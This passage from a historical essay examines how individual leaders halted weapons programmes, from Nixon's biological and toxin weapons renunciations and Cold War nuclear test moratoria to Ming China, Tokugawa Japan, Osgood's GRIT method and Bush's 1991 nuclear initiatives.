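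Nixon thought people would accept from him what they would not have accepted from Johnson, which is somewhat like the argument about hawks in the previous section. But this is his own flattering account, and much of the public pressure in 1969 already favoured restraint.

### Matthew Meselson's part

The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, was one of the programme's best-known critics and had encouraged scientists to sign the Johnson-era petition. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) reports that he and Kissinger ran into each other at an airport after Nixon had asked Kissinger to look into the subject. Meselson then gave Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had little military use.

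Meselson kept campaigning throughout the review. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol that circulated privately in September. Kissinger's telephone records for the day of the announcement include calls with Meselson and with Paul Doty, another Harvard scientist.

Meselson clearly had access to Kissinger, and his arguments resemble the questions Kissinger put to Vannoy in October. Showing that he changed the outcome is much harder. Laird asked for the review because of political trouble, the science advisers recommended renunciation in their own report, and the State Department also favoured it. Meselson probably made Kissinger a better-informed and more sceptical chairman, in a debate where the Joint Chiefs were already outnumbered.

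### The toxins loophole

NSDM 35 did not mention toxins. A toxin such as botulinum is a chemical, in that it does not reproduce or spread from person to person. But the toxins that interested the military came from living organisms, and nobody had yet synthesized them chemically. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep developing and stockpiling them despite Nixon's renunciation, and Army scientists had begun to use this loophole. The loophole also mattered for bacterial weapons, because a factory that grows bacteria for their toxins can also produce bacteria as weapons.

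In December 1969, within weeks of the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that the agencies disagreed over how to classify toxins. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a new study on Nixon's behalf.

When officials met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger asked what a toxin was. McRae defined a disease as the introduction of foreign matter into the body, and Kissinger asked whether nerve gas and mustard gas were not foreign matter too. Vannoy admitted that the military knew little about toxins, but he thought they might "prove to be the best thing we have". McRae worried about getting into biological production "by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, head of the government's information agency, thought that producing toxins biologically would undercut Nixon's November statement, and Kissinger feared that people would accuse the administration of making "a grandstand play".

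The officials agreed on three options, and this time opinion was much more divided.

| Option | Who recommended it |
|---|---|
| No ban: keep the right to develop and stockpile any toxin | The Joint Chiefs |
| Partial ban: give up toxins made biologically, but keep the right to develop and stockpile synthetic ones | The Defense Department, DuBridge and Kissinger |
| Full ban: give up toxin weapons however they are made | The State Department, the arms control agency and Shakespeare |

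David Packard, Laird's deputy, sent Kissinger the department's case for the partial ban, and Kissinger recommended the same to Nixon in writing. Kissinger was not convinced that toxins would be useful, but he did not want to rule out a possible weapon before the research was done. He also feared that if the United States gave up one synthetic chemical weapon, critics would ask why it did not give up all of them. Protecting the chemical programme, which had been a reason to renounce biological weapons in November, was now a reason not to renounce toxins entirely.

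Supporters of the full ban thought the partial one looked like a trick. It would forbid a poison made by bacteria but allow the same poison made by a chemist, and inspectors could not easily tell the two apart. Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, director of the arms control agency, warned that keeping the option would weaken the good impression made in November and complicate the Senate's approval of the Geneva Protocol.

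Nixon chose the full ban without holding a council meeting. The White House announced it on 14 February, and National Security Decision Memorandum 44 (NSDM 44) followed on 20 February. Kissinger's memorandum had recommended the partial ban, but somebody wrote "Option III", the full ban, on it above Nixon's initials. The State Department's historians could not identify the handwriting. Kissinger may have changed his advice in conversation, or Nixon may have preferred the other side's argument. Either way, Nixon chose an option that the Pentagon had opposed and that his closest adviser on the subject had not recommended in writing.

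A majority vote on toxins would probably have given a different result. If the seven who made recommendations had voted between a partial and a full ban, the Joint Chiefs would have cast the deciding vote, because the other six were split three to three. The Joint Chiefs wanted no ban at all, so they would presumably have chosen the partial one. This comparison is rough, since it gives the head of the information agency the same vote as the Defense Department. Even so, the toxins decision is better evidence than the biological one that a president's authority can produce more restraint than a committee would.

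Nixon did not have to give up much, however. According to the interagency study, the country held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of disabling ones for research, plus some obsolete poison bullets that the military was already removing. Kissinger expected chemical production methods to take at least three to five years to develop, so even the partial ban would have left the country without new toxin weapons until then. In practice, Nixon's full ban meant giving up the right to develop and stockpile synthetic toxins later.

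### What would have happened without him?

Much of the restraint was in place before Nixon's announcement. Laird had stopped most production, and Congress had restricted testing and transport and cut off money for new delivery systems. If Nixon had ignored the study, the United States would most likely have kept a small research programme with a few hundred pounds of ageing agents and little prospect of growth.

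McIntyre's amendment and Laird's production halt would still have fallen well short of a renunciation. The amendment restricted the weapons without banning them, and Laird had supported it partly because it would allow the biological research programme to continue. The halt was only a departmental order, so a later defence secretary could have lifted it, and Pine Bluff could have resumed work within a month. Laird also had no authority to commit the United States to the principles of the British draft treaty, which became the basis of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Only the president could make that commitment, or a public promise that would bind every department.

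A majority of the president's advisers would have made the same choice in November 1969. If the decision had required unanimity, it would have depended on Wheeler, who gave way in a meeting where he had no veto. With a veto, he might have held out longer or asked for more in return. The case therefore supports the argument that leaders can overcome a single opponent who would otherwise block a halt, but not the idea that a committee would never have agreed to one.

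Congress's role is the hardest to judge. Nixon told the council that the Armed Services Committee would oppose the decisions and that the administration must brief it. He had already decided by the time he met congressional leaders on the day of the announcement. If he was right about the committee, a bill to renounce biological weapons might have failed where his order succeeded. This is the strongest reason to think the renunciation needed a president, although it rests on Nixon's guess about the committee's reaction.

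The people who made the weapons were also missing from the discussion. The lists of participants for the meetings of 30 October and 18 November include neither the secretary of the Army nor anyone from Fort Detrick. Wheeler was an Army general, but he spoke for all the services, and biological weapons were not his priority. Laird had asked his staff to include the views of interested parts of the Defense Department in the study, so the programme's supporters could contribute in writing, but they could not argue their case in front of the president.

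Some outsiders wanted a more open process. A 25 August letter to Kissinger (Meselson CBW Archive, 1969) reported that a group discussing the review wanted "a very comprehensive study and debate" before the administration announced a position. The study was thorough, but the debate stayed inside the government.

Keeping the circle small excluded the people with the most reason to defend the programme, which probably made agreement easier. It may also have led to the toxins loophole. A scientist from Fort Detrick would have known that some of the laboratory's products were poisons, not germs, and might have pointed out in November that the order did not cover them.

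## How did single leaders halt nuclear testing, and what came of it?

Few officials wanted to defend biological weapons in 1969, but nuclear testing had determined defenders in every country that did it. A test explosion shows whether a warhead works and how powerful it is. During the Cold War, designers could not be confident in a lighter warhead for a new missile until they had exploded one. A country that stops testing keeps its weapons and can build more of the same kind, but it has trouble introducing new ones. A halt is therefore most disruptive when a government is about to replace its warheads and least disruptive when it has just done so.

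Soviet, American and French leaders all ordered halts between 1958 and 1992. In each case a leader later ordered testing to start again.

### Khrushchev and Eisenhower, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, to do the same. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party's leader, had become prime minister four days earlier, and the Soviet parliament, which never rejected the party leadership's proposals, approved the halt. The Soviet Union gave up little at first, because its scientists had finished their largest series of tests so far only days before.

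President Eisenhower also wanted a halt, but his advisers disagreed about it. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought a halt would improve the country's image as concern about radioactive fallout grew. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons laboratories, played down the danger. He and senior Pentagon officials believed the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In a 1958 report that the State Department has since published, a government technical working group could not agree whether a halt would help or harm the United States militarily.

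That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to study whether each could detect the other's tests. They concluded on 21 August that a detection system was feasible. The next day Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a ban began, which they did on 31 October.

Both sides used the remaining weeks before the deadline to test. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, wrote to President Eisenhower with plans for nine explosions in Nevada and called certain tests before the deadline essential to advancing weapons technology. Khrushchev's halt had lapsed by then, and Soviet scientists tested from the end of September until 3 November. The joint moratorium began only after that and rested on separate announcements rather than a signed agreement.

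A year later, Time magazine reported that Eisenhower had extended the American suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the AEC. They objected mainly because the halt was seriously hindering research on compact weapons with less fallout. At the end of December, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first and never ordered another test.

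This is better evidence for the power of a single leader than Nixon's decision on biological weapons. The two agencies that knew most about the weapons objected, with good reasons from their point of view, and the president overruled them. If each had held a veto, the moratorium would probably have ended by October 1959.

Khrushchev ended the moratorium himself. At a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, he told his weapons scientists that tests would resume. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would mostly benefit the United States. At the meal afterwards, Khrushchev told him in front of everyone to leave politics to the politicians. Soviet testing began again on 1 September, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. On 30 October, a Soviet aircraft dropped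 the most powerful bomb ever exploded.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would require, the American physicist Frank von Hippel explains in the interview *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). President Kennedy, under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted at least five or six inspections a year inside the Soviet Union, while Khrushchev, under pressure from his own hardliners, would accept no more than two or three. Either leader could order a halt to tests, but it was harder to make their armed forces accept foreign inspectors or trust a treaty with few inspections.

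### How Gorbachev was able to order a halt

Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party on 11 March 1985. On 10 June he wrote to President Reagan proposing that both countries stop testing. Reagan did not agree, and seven weeks after the letter Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop alone, starting on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

Gorbachev was in a stronger position than his recent predecessors. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister who had dominated Soviet weapons policy, had died in December 1984. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in Boston Review that when Yuri Andropov led the country, from 1982 to 1984, only he and Ustinov dealt with nuclear policy in detail. In July 1985 Gorbachev replaced the long-serving foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with his ally Eduard Shevardnadze.

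Gorbachev also changed how arms control policy was decided. Bidgood and Revill describe how he gave a larger role to the "Big Five", a commission with members from the party's Central Committee, the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB and the commission that ran the arms industry. They see this as part of how he consolidated power. But the agencies with the most to lose had seats on the Big Five, so his authority did not come from excluding them altogether.

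Checkel (1999), in *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires*, calls the general method an "end-around" strategy. Soviet leaders who wanted a large change in policy had to get around powerful organisations committed to the old one. Gorbachev did so by appointing supporters to important posts, running press campaigns and enlisting academics. Some of the best-known appointments came too late to explain the original halt and are more relevant to his decisions to renew it. Anatoly Chernyaev, for example, became his foreign policy assistant only in February 1986.

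It is less clear whom Gorbachev had to overrule in 1985. Bidgood and Revill found little archival material on how the halt originated. Zubok reports that nobody in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, opposed arms talks when Gorbachev took over, and that even members who later resisted his domestic reforms supported steps towards nuclear disarmament. The Politburo might therefore have voted for the halt too. But somebody had to propose it, and according to Abrams's (2001) review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, the idea did not come from the defence or foreign ministry.

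### Velikhov and the Western scientists

Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was one likely channel for such ideas. In 1983, after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles from space, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists to discuss arms control with Americans. The next year the Central Committee asked him to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he became a close adviser to Gorbachev.

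Von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, had been meeting Velikhov's committee since 1983. He and his colleagues hoped the Soviet scientists had influence but did not know whether they did, and had never heard of Gorbachev.

Other outsiders had pressed for a halt. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, an American leader of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, urged such a unilateral initiative in a speech in June 1984. Von Hippel thinks that Khrushchev's 1958 halt may have helped inspire the idea, and that the American campaign for a nuclear freeze persuaded Gorbachev's circle that Washington might respond. None of this proves that any one adviser or campaigner gave Gorbachev the idea.

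The scientists' part in monitoring the halt is much easier to trace. Reagan's officials had suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site in Kazakhstan. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed to von Hippel that a private group could check. He said "we do not need anyone's permission" to set up a laboratory to do this, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

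In May 1986 three Western groups came to Moscow to discuss seismic monitoring of the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. An international organisation of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman. The NRDC raised a million dollars from American foundations, and its seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

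They moved faster than the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo on the project, and hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities without getting anything in return. Alone with Velikhov afterwards, Gorbachev expressed doubts. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), he asks whether the project should go ahead, and in the 2019 interview he suggests that it should not. In both versions, Velikhov replies that the Americans are already there. Velikhov told von Hippel the story, and it may have been embellished. If it is roughly right, the most striking act of openness during the moratorium went ahead because an adviser acted before Gorbachev could change his mind.

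Later that month von Hippel explained the science to Gorbachev in person. Opponents of a test ban had argued that a cheater could wait for an earthquake and hide a small explosion in its vibrations. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian recording from 1979, when an earthquake near Alaska's Aleutian Islands had coincided with a half-kiloton explosion at the Kazakh test site, about 4,000 kilometres from the instruments. The earthquake hid the explosion at low frequencies, but its signal was much weaker at higher frequencies, between about 3 and 5 hertz, where the explosion stood out clearly.

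That answered the argument about earthquakes, but opponents also claimed that a country could cheat by testing in a huge, deep cavern, which would make the explosion's seismic signal 300 times smaller. If so, a 10-kiloton test would look like a blast of about 33 tons, far smaller than the one in von Hippel's recording. Von Hippel and colleagues consider the figure exaggerated. Stations close to the test site would also have detected much weaker signals than instruments in Norway could.

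### Why Reagan refused

Gorbachev renewed the halt in January 1986, alongside a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and again in May, after the Chernobyl accident. He extended it in August and again the following January. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19-month Soviet halt. After another American test in February 1987, Gorbachev allowed Soviet testing to resume.

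Reagan's officials refused to join, in part because some remembered that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow, recalled that they were determined "never to be taken in again" by a halt without verification. They also suspected propaganda, because Gorbachev had announced the halt publicly only a day after writing to Reagan about it. The White House had done something similar, rushing out an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

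The timing of the halt was a more substantial objection. Some American officials believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before it. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. Soviet weapons development had slowed considerably by 1985, whereas the United States was designing warheads for its new MX and Trident II missiles and wanted to test X-ray lasers, powered by nuclear explosions, for SDI. A Soviet document from 1986 discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on such weapons, so it was reasonable to suspect that Moscow stood to gain.

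Better verification would probably not have changed Reagan's mind. In December 1985 he concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and even perfect monitoring would not have ended that reliance. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) offers the further explanation that the administration was trying to tip the nuclear balance in its favour, which a test ban would have hindered, while describing its new weapons as stabilising.

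Eisenhower suspended nuclear testing against the advice of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. Reagan had much the same power to do so but chose not to use it.

### What the Soviet halt achieved

Gorbachev's moratorium led to no joint halt and no new legal limit on testing while it lasted. But American and Soviet experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and their governments agreed in September 1987 to begin full negotiations. In 1988 the two sides visited each other's test sites and ran a joint experiment in measuring explosions. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions came into force in 1990.

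Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject, and they cite several scholars who believe it reduced Western distrust. It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed. In September 1984, almost a year before the halt, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites, and his administration's alternative to a ban was to strengthen verification of the two older treaties. The 1988 programme looked more like what Reagan had been offering than what Gorbachev had asked for.

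The effect on Congress is clearer. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, held up the first seismic recording from Kazakhstan in the House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The measure did not become law, and the Reagan and Bush administrations resisted the idea. Supporters kept at it until Congress passed a law restricting American testing in 1992, more than five years after Gorbachev's moratorium ended.

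When Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests, he gave American legislators a reason to ask why their own government would not do the same. The NRDC project's seismologists made it much harder to answer that nobody could verify a halt.

### Mitterrand and Chirac, 1992 to 1996

The French president controls the country's nuclear weapons and could decide on testing without parliament's consent. On 8 April 1992 Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told the National Assembly that President François Mitterrand had suspended French tests for the rest of the year. Gorbachev had announced another Soviet moratorium in October 1991, and French environmental parties had just done well in regional elections. Mitterrand later extended the suspension.

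The main challenge came after March 1993, when conservatives won a large majority in parliament and formed a government under Édouard Balladur. Many conservatives wanted to resume testing, but Mitterrand refused as long as he was in office. In 1994 he predicted that his successors would not be able to resume testing either.

Jacques Chirac became president of France in May 1995, and on 13 June he announced a final series of eight nuclear tests in French Polynesia. The tests were meant to check a new submarine warhead and collect data that would let scientists later rely on computer simulations. The decision caused riots in Tahiti, boycotts of French wine and protests from governments around the Pacific, and polls found that most French people opposed it. Chirac went ahead but stopped after six tests. In January 1996 he declared that France had finished testing for good. France then signed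 the international treaty banning all nuclear tests and dismantled its test site.

The United States and Russia did not resume their own tests in response to Chirac. China had never joined the moratorium and kept testing until July 1996.

Mitterrand's halt shows that a president can maintain restraint against a hostile parliamentary majority. His successor, who had the same powers, cancelled the halt almost immediately, but he also gave up testing permanently once he had the data he wanted. As in 1958, it was easier to stop after a final round of tests.

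### The paradox of state strength

Velikhov and his American friends achieved a surprising amount in the Soviet Union. Political scientists had expected outside groups to have the most influence in democracies, and on subjects less sensitive than national security. Evangelista (1995) argued in *The paradox of state strength* that a centralised state can be both harder for outsiders to enter and easier for them to change.

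In a centralised state, few people have access to the leader, and officials can block almost everyone else. But an adviser who persuades the leader needs to persuade hardly anyone else, because the organisations below will normally carry out the leader's orders. In a decentralised state, advocates can approach legislators, agencies and the press, but so can their opponents, and one institution may block what another has agreed to.

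The Soviet Union became much more open after 1989. According to Evangelista, scientists who favoured disarmament could then promote their ideas more freely but had less success getting the government to adopt them. Checkel found much the same in the new Russia of the 1990s, where so many people offered advice that each had less influence. Young researchers marvelled at how easily they could reach policymakers, while Georgy Arbatov, who had advised Soviet leaders directly, complained of confusion.

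The new openness also helped opponents of disarmament. Evangelista notes that it improved the prospects for alliances between Russians and Americans who wanted to develop new weapons. His companion chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), quotes Shevardnadze as saying that directives from above work only where people share the leadership's interests or are bound to it by "obedience and fear". By the end of the 1980s, the Soviet leadership could not rely on either condition.

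The monitoring project fits the argument well. In Moscow, one adviser got it approved over a weekend, though the Politburo would later dislike it. Evangelista found that senior officials in the United States were unenthusiastic but had little effect, because middle-ranking and junior officials handled the permits under ordinary rules. Exporting sensitive equipment was fairly easy, while getting visas for Soviet scientists was difficult. A decentralised state can allow something its leaders dislike because nobody coordinates the decisions.

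The events of 1958 to 1961 support the first half of the argument, about access. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash, an organisation that brings scientists together to discuss arms control, wrote to propose a meeting in Geneva to help with technical disagreements in the test ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to write to the Central Committee about sending a delegation, and the matter did not reach the party's Secretariat until 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

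Sakharov was one of the country's most valued weapons scientists and could put his case to Khrushchev directly, without going through the Secretariat, but it made no difference. In a centralised state, an adviser's influence depends heavily on whether the leader is already inclined to listen. Checkel makes a related point that Soviet institutions can explain Gorbachev's strategy for changing policy but not his goals.

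Evangelista's contrast between the two systems is less useful for decisions that an American president can make alone, such as joining the 1958 moratorium. The United States was as decentralised then as in the 1980s, yet Eisenhower stopped the tests without waiting for Congress. The contrast works better for the long campaign in Congress after 1986, when advocates had plenty of access but could not get a president to act.

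France, which political scientists often class as a strong state, supports the idea that centralised governments can change direction quickly. In 1995 the protesters had the support of governments and most of the French public, but they could not persuade the president, who alone made the decision. France had no upheaval like the Soviet collapse, so its case cannot test whether opening up a political system reduces outsiders' influence.

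That part of the argument is the hardest to test even in the Soviet case, because the economy was collapsing, Gorbachev was losing power, and the Cold War was ending, all at the same time. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex accounts of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few rudimentary accounts of the economic pressure on it. Gorbachev said in 1986, about the arms race in general, that the country was at the limit of its capabilities. Economic strain may have made him receptive to the scientists.

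Opponents of nuclear testing also gained influence in the United States, without any comparable change in its institutions. Evangelista gives von Hippel and two members of the NRDC much of the credit for President Clinton's 1993 decision not to resume testing. They had failed to persuade the Reagan and Bush administrations, but Clinton's was more sympathetic. This suggests that who holds office can matter as much as how centralised the state is.

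The greater openness that weakened Velikhov's position also allowed Soviet citizens to oppose testing. In 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a mass movement against the tests in Kazakhstan, and thousands demonstrated. The last explosion there took place that October. When the military tested at its Arctic site in October 1990, the regional leadership in Arkhangelsk protested. Military officers in the Soviet parliament still argued for more tests, but the Soviet Union carried out no more, and Russia has not tested a nuclear weapon since. Gorbachev's 1985 halt had come about much faster but lasted only 19 months.

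## Does one leader's restraint survive the presence of rivals?

Gorbachev could halt Soviet nuclear tests but not American ones. How much one leader can restrain a technology depends on how control of it is divided among actors, and two of the best-known historical examples of restraint come from rulers who had no close rival.

### Ming China and Tokugawa Japan

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa, before the voyages ended. The fleets carried up to 28,000 men, and the largest ships may have been over 100 metres long, although some historians doubt that wooden ships of that size could have sailed.

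The geographer Jared Diamond made this a famous example in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). By his account, the court eunuchs who supported the voyages lost a power struggle, and because China was a single empire, one decision stopped the fleets everywhere. Europe was divided among many rulers. Several refused to give Columbus ships before the king and queen of Spain, who had also turned him down once, agreed. When Spain grew rich from the Americas, its rivals followed. Diamond argues that no European ruler could have stopped exploration, because an explorer could always ask another ruler.

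Diamond's other example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and by 1600, he writes, Japan had more and better guns than any other country. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had just united Japan after a long civil war, confined gunmaking to a few towns and then required a licence for each gun. Later they issued licences only for government guns and ordered fewer and fewer of them. Diamond says that Japan ended up almost without working guns, and that it could do this safely because it was a populous, isolated island. Some European rulers disliked guns too, but any country that gave up guns would soon have been overrun by neighbours that kept them. Japan's isolation ended after American warships arrived in 1853.

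Historians dispute much of this. No single decision ended the Chinese voyages. The Hongxi emperor suspended them when he took the throne in 1424, but he died within a year, and his son sent out one more fleet in 1431. After that, no emperor ordered another. The voyages were expensive, and the Ming had a serious rival on land. The Mongols threatened the northern frontier and captured an emperor in 1449, so the court had good reason to spend its money on soldiers instead of ships. Chinese merchants also kept sailing abroad, often illegally, so seafaring continued after this kind of state expedition ended. The Ming showed no such restraint with weapons they needed, and their officials copied Portuguese cannon when these reached China in the 1520s.

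Japan's shoguns restricted guns rather than banning them. They and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and the historian David Howell has described how farmers kept them to scare wild animals away from crops. Japan also had more than two centuries of peace after the shogun's army crushed a large rebellion in 1638, so demand for guns would have fallen under almost any policy. Controlling gunmakers helped the shoguns keep the regional lords weak, so the policy was partly a way to win a domestic rivalry.

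Both stories fit the claim that a ruler can neglect a technology for a long time if no rival is likely to exploit this, but neither is good evidence that one order can end a technology. Japan supports the first claim better than China does, because the shoguns' system of government had changed little by 1853. Pressure then came from outside, and the Japanese quickly acquired modern guns.

### How rivals change the odds

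Suppose three rival states can each develop a weapon, and each has a leader who can halt that state's work alone. If each leader independently has a 0.7 probability of doing so, the chance that all three stop is 0.7³, or about 0.34. The table shows the chance for other numbers of rivals and for leaders who are more likely to stop.

| Rivals who must all stop | Each stops with probability 0.7 | Each stops with probability 0.9 |
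|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

For three rivals to have a 0.7 chance of all stopping, each would need to stop with probability 0.89. The calculation is the same as for a committee in which every member has a veto, except that nobody can overrule three sovereign states the way a president can overrule a committee. Giving each leader more power at home helps only if it makes that leader more likely to stop.

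But rivals watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose the first leader stops with probability 0.7, and each of the other two then follows with probability 0.9. The chance that all three stop rises to 0.57. If the others instead see an opportunity to get ahead, and each follows with probability 0.3, it falls to 0.06. Even if the first leader were certain to stop, it would be only 0.09.

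### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's halt

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to make rivals more likely to follow, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out, and invites the other to respond in some form. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. If not, the first side can go back to its old policy, having lost little.

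Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, say that the steps should come in several fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons. The rival should not be able to predict them, but the side taking them should announce each one publicly before carrying it out. That side should also keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing at first, because a single gesture is easy to dismiss as a trick.

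A rival who behaves well when little is at stake may cheat when the stakes rise. In a 2021 article on GRIT, Bidgood cites this objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that the method has no safeguard against such cheating. The temptation grows with each round because each step is larger than the last. Osgood may have seen the danger, since in 1980 he expanded his conditions to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

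The standard example of GRIT is President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the Soviet Union also refrained. Five days after the speech, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly article, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline". That summer they and Britain signed the partial test ban treaty. The two sides also made matching cuts in military budgets, troops in central Europe and production of material for bombs.

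Kennedy's announcement may not have caused much of the exchange. In the same speech he said that the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. Both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, so they had less to lose by stopping, and both could go on testing underground.

It is also doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center article says he knew the book. Bidgood found it listed in a guide to Kennedy's papers as sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but that does not show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

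By autumn the exchange was slowing. In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it had worked too well. Soviet leaders had begun to offer steps of their own, so Washington had to match them or damage the improved mood. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was coming. A leader who starts such an exchange alone cannot control how far the rival will want to take it.

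Kennedy and Khrushchev could not stop other countries from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing there until 1974, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

In August 1991 Communist hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They also feared that the Soviet Union would break up, which could have turned one nuclear rival into several. More than 3,000 long-range nuclear weapons were outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and short-range ones were in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics, although the Americans did not know this at the time.

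Bush's advisers disagreed about how bad a Soviet breakup would be. At a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, Cheney argued that the voluntary breakup of the Soviet Union was in America's interest. James Baker, the secretary of state, reminded him of the war in Yugoslavia. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, later wrote that he had seen a benefit in dividing control of the long-range weapons among several republics, because it would reduce the size of any one attack. The National Security Archive (2016), which recounts the meeting, calls this shocking. Bush pressed for large disarmament steps while Gorbachev was still in office to answer them, and the council agreed.

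Bush announced the result on television on 27 September, 22 days later. Bidgood and Revill write that he developed the plan with virtually no input from the wider government. Susan Koch, a former American official, writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) that allies were told only at the highest level, hours before the speech. John Major, the British prime minister, raised two points, but it was too late for detailed consultation.

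The largest cuts were to tactical weapons, which are short-range nuclear weapons for use on or near a battlefield:

- The United States withdrew about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 warheads for short-range Lance missiles from Europe. It destroyed them along with another 400 such weapons stored at home.
- The Navy removed all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft. It destroyed about half and put the rest in storage, including 100 nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles.
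- Long-range bombers came off alert, as did the older Minuteman II missiles that the United States was due to eliminate under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July.
- Bush cancelled mobile versions of two intercontinental missiles, one of them the MX, and a new short-range missile for bombers.

Cheney and his staff believed that tactical weapons based abroad and at sea were essential for protecting and reassuring allies. But NATO members were already pressing to have some of them removed, and several senior American officers thought that precise conventional weapons could now serve many of the same purposes. Some in the Navy were interested in taking nuclear Tomahawks off surface ships. The National Security Archive describes naval weapons as a longstanding obstacle in arms talks until Bush ordered a change. Both accounts may be right, since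 the Navy could have been willing to stop carrying the weapons but unwilling to give them up in negotiations.

The Senate had also voted earlier that September against funding the mobile missiles and the new bomber missile, all of which Bush then cancelled. As with biological weapons in 1969, the president's announcement partly continued what legislators had begun.

### Gorbachev's answer

Bush also asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. On 5 October an American delegation landed in Moscow to argue for a positive reply. Soon after it arrived, the Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would broadcast that evening.

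Few people had worked on the reply. Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, wrote in his diary (translated by the National Security Archive, 1991) that he and two others spent two days preparing the text, while a group of ministers, advisers and generals worked on the measures. They hurried Gorbachev onto television so that he would not seem to be acting at the Americans' bidding. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, approved the statement in general terms. Gorbachev promised to send him a general with the details but apparently forgot, and he did not inform the leaders of the other republics.

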